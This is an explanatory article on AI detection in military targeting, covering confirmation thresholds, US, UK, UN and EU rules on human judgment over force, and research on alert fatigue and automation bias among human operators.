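Courts and armed forces apply the presumption of civilian status using standards of reasonableness. Commanders are hardly ever certain, so the presumption would rule out nearly every attack if any doubt counted. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonable person with the attacker's information could have believed that the victim was a combatant.

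US rules of engagement in Iraq required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. President Obama's 2013 guidance for strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured.

Neither phrase has an official percentage, so two officers can both believe they are following the rule while accepting different error rates. If one takes reasonable certainty to mean 70% and the other takes it to mean 95%, and each makes 100 attacks at exactly that level, the first will hit about 30 wrong targets and the second about five.

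Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* against reducing the standard to a fixed percentage. They think the certainty an attacker needs depends on the situation, including what the attack would gain and the harm a mistake would cause. The cost rule for setting thresholds also varies with the situation, but it still gives a number for each one. The variation is therefore an argument against using one number for every attack, and a weaker argument against using numbers at all.

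Some of the uncertainty is about the law, which is a harder problem. Two lawyers could agree that a man is 95% likely to be delivering food to fighters and still disagree about whether that makes him a lawful target. More accurate detection would not settle their disagreement, because a confidence score covers only questions of fact, such as whether an object is a truck.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

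The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every target, though many people read it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US government deliberately treats "appropriate" as flexible, and that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A person may assess an area, decide to deploy a weapon there, and let it select targets itself.

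The directive requires an operator to select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, the category closest to the gate described here. One selection can cover a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain type wherever it may be. If a formation of ten vehicles includes an ambulance that the detection model labelled as a tank, a single selection could therefore cover the ambulance too.

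A weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself after activation. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Some operator-supervised defensive systems, such as those that intercept missiles aimed at a ship, are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

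The directive calls for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on them, but it gives no figures. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", again without a number. The directive also does not require an operator to see the confidence score.

An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it substantially outside what officials approved. Whether lowering a confirmation threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as substantial is open to interpretation. Under the cost rule, the lower threshold would mean that the designers treat a false tasking as about six times as bad as a miss, instead of 19 times.

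Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving the phrase about human judgment as unclear as it was in the 2012 version. One reason to leave it somewhat vague is that a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile over open sea, while a team watching a house in a city may have days. A rule detailed enough for the house could keep the crew from stopping the missile in time. But the directive could set separate requirements for the two cases, as it already does for senior review.

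The AI company Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit by contract, refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any such model in an autonomous weapon.

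### Pressure to rewrite the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. That deadline passed on 3 September, and the published directive still dates from January 2023. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", but the memorandum also orders the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

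One expert quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives. It can do so without a vote in Congress, but the law now requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of changes and waivers.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would write the directive's "appropriate levels" phrase and review process into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to intervene, that systems keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and that near misses be reported to a central repository. An investigator could use those records to find a detection's score and the threshold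 in force. But because the "appropriate levels" phrase is flexible, writing it into law would not guarantee a sign-off for each target.

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is doubtful how far it covers a planning platform such as Maven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House Armed Services Committee clause that would extend the policy to AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The clause probably matters more than any new rule on autonomous weapons for a gate that only proposes targets to people.

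A separate bipartisan bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes its other main requirement as "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a person who merely monitors a weapon might satisfy this requirement. The non-AI source could also be wrong. In Minab, an old entry in a database kept by people might have counted as independent confirmation that the school was a naval facility.

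*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September doubted approval would be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A new text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was still a bill. A clause from either earlier version becomes law only if it is in the final text that both chambers pass.

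### British policy and the UN talks

In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The policy does not require a person to approve every target as it appears, because people can also exercise control by limiting a weapon's operation in advance. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, treats the American and British wordings as different policies built on the same law.

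Under its 2025 defence review, Britain plans a "digital targeting web" that connects sensors, decision-makers and weapons. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control under such plans and criticizes the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, nobody can estimate how often human reviewers approve a wrong target.

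States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. About 30 countries have called for a ban, which the United States does not support. An expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. As 2026 ends, no binding treaty on autonomous weapons is in force.

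A treaty might not cover the approval step described here. The group's 2025 draft concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A system that waits for an operator's approval would fall outside that description, even if the operator approved everything. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people in the United States also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

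### Two people for a face match

European civilian law has a more exact rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

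The rule also has a civilian exception, which lets EU or national law drop the second person for police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule has not yet taken effect because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the relevant duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

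How much a second person helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. In the first worked example, ten of 60 proposals were wrong and one operator caught seven. A second operator who independently caught 70% of errors would reduce the wrong approvals from three to an average of 0.9. If both operators looked at the same blurred image and were fooled by the same three vehicles, the second would catch none of them. The Act requires separate verification, which prevents one person from endorsing the other's answer without checking it, but it doesn't require them to use different evidence.

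### Should the law set a number?

None of these treaties, laws and policies sets a minimum confidence score or probability for action. The EU Act specifies the number of reviewers and requires developers to declare their systems' accuracy, but it sets no common minimum accuracy.

The best argument for setting a confirmation threshold in law is that the software already contains one, chosen by a developer or commander. A public limit would give that choice to people who answer to voters. It would also be harder to relax under pressure. British police chiefs relaxed their limit when forces complained about lost leads.

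Drink-driving law is a precedent for combining a general standard with a fixed threshold. Many countries prohibit driving while impaired and also set an alcohol limit, which is easier to enforce. A driver below the limit can still be guilty of driving while impaired.

But a breath test measures the same substance in every driver, whereas a score of 0.95 can mean different things in two detectors, or in the same detector on two days. A supplier could also meet a minimum score without improving its detector. Dividing every logit by 0.5, for example, raises a score of 0.80 to 0.94, but the model is wrong exactly as often as before.

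Commanders might also treat a legal minimum as permission to attack and stop checking once a detection reached it, although Article 57 would still require any further feasible check. Even a 95% standard would allow 650 strikes on the wrong target out of 13,000, the number of strikes reported for the war against Iran.

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called on Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defensive systems. A minimum time avoids the problem of scores, and auditors could easily check it from the system's records. But five seconds is seldom enough to consult another source. Even the pace that Army leaders hope for would allow more than a minute per target.

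A maximum error rate, like the one Lonkar proposes for financial documents, would be better than a minimum confidence score, because a supplier couldn't meet it by rescaling the scores. Lawmakers could require tests in conditions like those of the planned operation, while keeping the duties to verify targets and resolve doubt in place for every attack. Evidence of the error rate would be hard to get, because tests can't reproduce every battlefield and somebody has to find out what a strike hit.

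## Why do operators stop responding to alerts?

Every sign-off rule depends on an operator still paying attention to what the software flags. Special operators in Somalia openly gave up on Maven's early models and disconnected them. More often, operators develop alert fatigue, and their response to alerts gradually weakens.

Rest would not cure most of what is called alert fatigue. Some operators have learned that most alerts are false and want better evidence before they act. Others have more alerts than time, so they only glance at even the alerts they take seriously. And people who see the same prompt hundreds of times can stop taking it in (habituation). These causes need different remedies, but a supervisor who only counts ignored alerts can't tell them apart.

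### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an operator can tell targets from clutter and how willing the operator is to say "target". *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the version that researchers commonly apply to automated aids. Each look at an image gives the operator some amount of evidence for a target. Real targets give more evidence on average than clutter, but the amount varies along a bell curve for each, and the two curves overlap. The operator says "target" when the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion.

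Let *H* be the share of real targets that the operator accepts and *F* the share of false detections. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and *c* gives the position of the criterion:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A positive *c* means the operator is reluctant to say yes. The figures for these four operators are invented.

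| Operator | Real targets accepted | False detections accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the software moderately | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Has seen many false alarms | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Has too little time for each box | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Dismisses nearly everything by habit | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.6 |

Operators who have seen many false alarms can still tell a truck from a rock as well as before, so more recognition training would not help them. Rushed operators need fewer detection boxes to review or more colleagues to share the work. Operators who dismiss boxes by habit aren't using the image at all. To measure these differences, a team has to insert test detections with known answers and record how often operators accept the correct ones and how often they accept the false ones.

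Some reluctance after false alarms is sensible. If a share *p* of alerts is true and missing a target is as bad as confirming a false alert, the operator should confirm an alert only when the image is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a target as from clutter. The next table applies this rule to an operator with a *d*′ of 2.

| Alerts that are true | Evidence ratio needed | Real targets accepted | False detections accepted |
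|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 95% | 38% |
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 3.4% | 28 | 25% | 0.4% |

The last row uses the precision from the hypothetical search of 500 square kilometres, where 32 of 932 boxes contained real vehicles. An operator with a *d*′ of 2 who followed this rule would accept only about eight of those 32, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that operators recognize every vehicle they look at.

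How bad each mistake is also matters. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false acceptance, the ratio needed at 10% precision drops from 9 to 1, and the operator should accept 84% of the real targets. Commanders can therefore counteract some of the reluctance by explaining the harm a miss would do. Bartlett and McCarley report that people move their criterion in the right direction after an alert, but by less than the ideal amount.

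### Acting on an alert and relaxing without one

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing when there is no alert. An operator complies by opening a box and relies on the software by not checking the parts of the map it left empty. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge went out of range, which happened in half of the 80 scored trials. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had an aid that was right in 60% of trials. The imperfect aid came in two versions, one whose 32 errors were all false alarms and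 one whose 32 errors were all misses.

| Aid | Sensitivity to gauge failures (*d*′) | Seconds to respond, in trials with a true alert |
|---|---|---|
| None (comparable trials) | 3.03 | 0.91 |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| 60% right, false alarms only | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| 60% right, misses only | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms still agreed with 93% of its true alerts, but they took four times as long to respond as students with a perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as quickly as those with a perfect aid, so misses did not reduce their compliance.

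False alarms also damaged reliance. Even before any alert or failure, students with the false-alarm aid steered worse than those with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. In an earlier drone simulation, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention from other tasks to the raw readings.

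The gauge experiment found no significant change in the students' overall criterion, but with about eight people in each group, it could have missed one. The overall figure also combines decisions made after an alert with decisions made without one.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler measured reliance and compliance separately in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with and without a red or green cue, and the experimenters calculated how far each cue shifted the students' threshold for reporting the digit. Compliance with the red cue stayed about the same whether 75% or 95% of green cues were right. Reliance on the green cue vanished when only 75% of red cues were right, even though 90% of green cues were right. The students would have scored better if they had always followed the cues.

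This asymmetry can't be explained only by people noticing false alarms more easily than misses, because whenever the aid was on, every image came with a red or green cue, and the students learned after each trial whether they had been right. Noticing probably matters more in target detection, where an operator who opens a box sees the rock that caused the false alarm but gets no report of a launcher that the software missed.

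Losing reliance has an advantage when a model misses many targets. An operator who no longer trusts an empty screen may search the original imagery and find a vehicle the model did not box, though this search leaves less time to review the boxes.

### The 70% rule of thumb

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 comparisons between aided and unaided people in 2007 and concluded that an aid does more harm than good when it is right less than about 70% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that threshold ran from 63% to 77%.

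Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was good enough for air traffic controllers' main screens. They used the size of each effect, whereas the first analysis had counted only whether effects were statistically significant. Their break-even point was 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies showed any harm, and both came from the same research group: the gauge experiment and a drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a break-even point.

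The 70% figure is also a poor guide to detection floors because it measures accuracy, which mostly reflects the empty cases when targets are rare, as in RAND's example. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft tool, which passed the 65% mark if they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly not flagged and failed if they counted none. They also looked for a break-even level of precision but found no reliable relationship between precision and benefit.

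Evidence from radar imagery is more directly relevant. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), describes an experiment in which 12 people looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 radar images, once with cue boxes and once without. Every image also contained a similar-looking truck and a van. The software found up to 51 suspicious regions in an image, but the experimenters showed only the four that stood out most.

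Overall, people located the launcher in 79% of images with or without the boxes. With boxes they were more confident, but not more accurate. The average hid large differences:

| Cues | Launcher found | Average time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 5.5 s |
| Four boxes, none on a vehicle | 71% | 8.3 s |
| Boxes on the launcher and the truck, two on clutter | 80% | 5.0 s |
| Boxes on all three vehicles, one on clutter | 88% | 4.2 s |

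See and colleagues concluded that an aid whose cues are all false is worse than none. Their comparison isn't quite fair, because the 79% covers all 180 images, while the 71% comes from only the 60 in which the software missed every vehicle. Some of those 60 may have been harder for people too.

The last two rows both have one correct box and three wrong ones, so the kind of error seems to matter as well as the number. A box on the wrong vehicle is an understandable mistake, and it may also have helped participants find the launcher. They knew it would be near two other vehicles, so three boxes close together pointed to the right area.

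In an earlier radar experiment that See and colleagues review, people located 67% of targets without help from software. With the software, they located 93% when it added no false alarms, 90% when it added one per image, and 67% when it added three.

These laboratory results probably predict the direction of effects in real operations better than their size. Half of the trials in the gauge experiment contained a failure and every image in the Scud experiment contained the launcher, but real targets are far rarer. The participants also had little at stake and worked for an hour or two, whereas an operator may work long shifts for months without learning which decisions were right.

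### Doctors, network analysts and the letter P

Hospitals have far more experience with ignored alerts than armies do. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override can be the right decision, since a doctor may know that the patient has taken the flagged drugs together for years.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the causes in a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a visit, which suggests overload. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. But responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although one would expect a decline if clinicians simply wore out.

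For a study published in 2022, Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed analysts who watch computer networks for intruders. The analysts attributed most of their unwanted alarms to legitimate activity that their tools had correctly detected. The military equivalent is a correct detection of a farmer's truck. A stricter score cut-off would do little to prevent this alert, because the truck may well score 0.95. The operator needs a way to mark the truck as known, and the system should raise it again only for a reason such as a new location.

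Operators can also get so used to a safety check that they clear it by reflex. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, often stopped with an unclear error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, writes in an opinion piece for Military Times that operators restarted the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. The messages rarely meant anything, so pressing P became automatic. Software flaws led to six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. In one case the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

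More attentive operators might not have prevented this, because the message did not distinguish a harmless interruption from a dangerous one. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was close to zero before habit had any effect. A target alert that shows only a box and a score has a milder form of the same defect. The habit operators form depends on which answer is usually right. Operators who see mostly false boxes learn to dismiss them, while the Therac-25 operators had learned to continue, which is closer to routine approval.

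### When false alarms do little harm

People are less likely to ignore frequent false alarms if they can check them. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues showed this in 2014 in a simulated chemical plant, with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants could not see the data behind an alarm, they ignored many of the alarms that were usually false. When they could check the data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took extra effort. They started ignoring alarms again when a second task became more demanding.

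Several of the older target-detection studies that See and colleagues review also found that poor aids helped. In one, the software found 90% of targets but marked 40% of the harmless objects. People still did better with it than without it, though they took about 25% longer. In another, participants said that more than four false alarms per image distracted them, but too few made them uneasy.

An operator who can check an alert by opening last week's image of the same place with one click may tolerate a share of false alarms that would otherwise make people stop responding. The same share may be intolerable if the only way to check is to send a drone. An operator who also has to fly the aircraft or answer the radio will probably tolerate fewer false alarms.

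### What the remedies cost

Raising the confidence floor would give operators fewer false alerts, but the system would also miss more real targets. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) gives figures for this tradeoff from a simulated subway checkpoint, where 30 of every 100 bags contained a forbidden item. The software classified 80% of the bags correctly and, in one version, divided its alerts into "Danger" and the less certain "Warning". Together, these alerts flagged 24 of the 30 items, with 14 false alerts. Keeping only "Danger" would cut the false alerts to 5 but flag only 17 of the items.

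The trade-off looks better when targets are rare. If the same software searched 10,000 bags with ten forbidden items among them, dropping "Warning" would remove about 1,280 false alerts and lose two or three items. But precision would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%, and few operators would trust the alerts more as a result. Raising the floor therefore reduces overload much more than it reduces distrust.

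Zhou also tested a mode that hid every bag the software judged safe, as a hard detection floor does. With 80% reliable software, this mode would hide six of the 30 forbidden items. Participants with 70% reliable software considered it unacceptable. Those with 90% reliable software rated it highest, although it would still hide three forbidden items.

Grouping alerts is safer when they are repeated detections of the same object. If a rock triggers an alert in every frame of a video, the system can show one box and alert the operator again only if the object moves or its score changes markedly. This hides no separate target if the software has matched the detections correctly. Grouping by area is riskier. Suppose ten different shapes in a field each have an independent 5% chance of being a launcher. The chance that at least one is a launcher is about 40%, and if there is one, an operator who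 checks a single shape and dismisses the group will probably miss it.

Graded alerts hide nothing, but the evidence for them is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley cite several experiments in which people did better with graded alerts than with yes-or-no ones, and others that found no benefit. In their own experiments, people used a 93% reliable aid to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common, and the graded version made little difference. Zhou found no significant difference at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90%, people did worse with graded alerts than with yes-or-no ones, and worse than the software would have done alone. That result comes from six people, so it's a weak reason to reject grading. A more practical worry is that operators may learn to ignore the lower grade. If Zhou's screeners ignored every "Warning" at 80% reliability, they would miss the same seven items as with the higher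 floor.

The sorted list described earlier replaces the cut-off with a ranking that puts the best detections first. In the 500-square-kilometre example, two operators who started at the top would find 29 of the 32 vehicles in the first 55 boxes, in about half an hour. The remaining 877 boxes contain only three vehicles, about one in every 292, and would take the pair more than seven hours to check. If they stop early, they miss up to three vehicles, but if they carry on, they have to spot those three among hundreds of false detections.

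## Why do operators approve wrong detections?

Most detections that reach an operator at the confirmation threshold are correct, so the operator gets used to approving them, which is the opposite of alert fatigue. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert.

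An operator who approves a strike on a tractor that the model labelled "launcher" makes an error of commission. If the operator doesn't examine a valley because the screen shows no boxes there, and so misses a real launcher, that is an error of omission. Sign-off can prevent only errors of commission, because operators don't sign off areas where the model detects nothing. For the same reason, an omission leaves no decision for an investigator to question.

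### How a strict threshold encourages approval

Suppose a gate sends an operator ten proposals a day and 98% of them are correct. A false one then arrives about every five days, and about a third of five-day periods contain none. An operator who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time and may never find out about the mistakes.

Even an attentive operator has reason to approve nearly every proposal. Under the signal detection rule described earlier, an operator should demand less evidence from the image when proposals are right more often. The table applies that rule to an invented operator with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 2. The last column uses the ratio of harms from the earlier strike example.

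| Precision | One false proposal every | False proposals accepted if both mistakes are equally bad | False proposals accepted if a false tasking is 99 times as bad as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | half day | 38% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2 days | 68% | 3% |
| 98% | 5 days | 83% | 9% |
| 99.8% | 50 days | 98% | 42% |

At 98% precision, an operator who considers approving a false target and rejecting a real one equally bad should accept 83% of the false proposals. An operator who fully accounts for the harm of a wrongful strike should accept only 9%, but would also reject about a quarter of the real targets. A commander who sees that many real targets rejected will probably ask the operator to be less strict.

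Experiments support the link between accuracy and acceptance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Missing what is rare

People also overlook things they seldom encounter. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

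Some of those misses may have been accidental responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that they had got into a rhythm of pressing "no". Two years later, Michael Van Wert and colleagues gave people the same option in a harder search of simulated baggage scans, and they still missed many of the rare targets.

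An operator searching boxes just above the detection floor rarely sees a real target, whereas one working at the confirmation threshold rarely sees a false proposal. The percentages may not carry over, because finding a tool among other objects is a different task from noticing a wrong label. But an operator who has pressed "accept" 49 times in a row could well fall into the same habit.

A related problem may arise in breast cancer screening when software sorts scans by how likely they are to show cancer. A radiologist who reads only the high-risk scans sees far more cancers than usual and may unconsciously become readier or slower to report one, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. A confirmation threshold increases the share of real targets far more, perhaps from 1% in the original images to 98% in the proposals.

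### Friend or enemy, in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how advice changes the way people identify military aircraft. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The experimenters presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

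People changed their answer 23% of the time. There were two possible answers and the advice was wrong half the time, so the adviser must have disagreed with them in about half of the rounds. If almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser had supported, people changed their answer in roughly 46% of disagreements.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a little more knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People changed their answers more often after advice from a well-tested human analyst than from a well-tested algorithm, but the algorithm had more influence when both were still in testing.

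The switching rate measures influence, not necessarily bias, because a switch could correct a mistake as well as cause one. The volunteers got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so taking advice was often reasonable.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answer 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the civilians. The researchers think military education and experience with AI may have helped, but say they cannot prove it.

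A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at telling the aircraft apart, so they had less need of advice. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The cadets also differed from the civilians in being mostly men and taking part three years later, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. Even so, the result is some evidence against the fear that military training makes people obey machines. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the opposite was true of the civilians.

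### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test. The experimenters first reminded participants that mistakes could mean killing children. Participants then saw eight aerial images, one after another, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each image had a symbol marking it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could reconsider their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

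The robot said that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its advice was random. The advice contradicted their judgments in half of the 12 trials.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

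A humanlike appearance made little difference. Online, people deferred to a talking humanoid 68% of the time and to a plain machine that displayed its advice as text 65% of the time. They were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the task seriously.

People who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who didn't. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring when unsure would have been sensible if the robot had been better at the task, but participants believed it had an ability that it didn't have, and they got no feedback that could have corrected them. Operators who never learn what a strike hit also lack that feedback.

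Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military identification and that they did not test experts. Participants also could not recheck the evidence once the symbol was gone, so an operator who can open another image of the same place is better off than they were.

### Radiologists and nurses with bad advice

Experts can follow wrong advice even with the evidence in front of them, as Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer suspicion and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

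| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The system was not real, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to clinical practice. A tool that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read the same images without any suggestions.

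Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine doctors looked for aneurysms, or bulging blood vessels, in brain scans. Inexperienced readers gave normal ratings in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven when the software wrongly marked an aneurysm in the same cases. Very experienced readers gave 19 normal ratings both times. With so few readers, chance could explain some of the difference between the groups.

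Morey, Rayo and Woods (*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, 2025) studied nurses using joint activity testing, which tests people and software together on cases where the software does well, moderately and badly. In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10 (described in the team's AI Frontiers article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). Some had no AI, while others saw a predicted risk of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or both.

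The researchers measured how well the nurses' ratings separated patients heading for an emergency from the rest. Compared with no AI, the separation increased by 53% to 67% when the AI's predictions were most accurate and dropped by 96% to 120% when they were most misleading. A drop of 100% means the nurses were equally worried about both groups, and a bigger drop means they worried more about the patients who were not heading for an emergency. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

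The nurses had done well without AI on some of the cases that the software got badly wrong. The team found no sign that the nurses were trying less hard or deliberately deferring to the software, and suggested that the prediction changed how they interpreted the patient's condition. If that also happens in target detection, an operator may look carefully at an object wrongly marked "launcher" and still see a launcher.

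These experiments each lasted between 10 and 50 cases, too few for people to develop the habits of a months-long deployment. They show that people defer to advice before such habits form. The only evidence of what happens later comes from accidents and the accounts of people who did the work.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar. Both can fire automatically or only when a person decides to. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them because the Army and Navy use similar technology in different ways.

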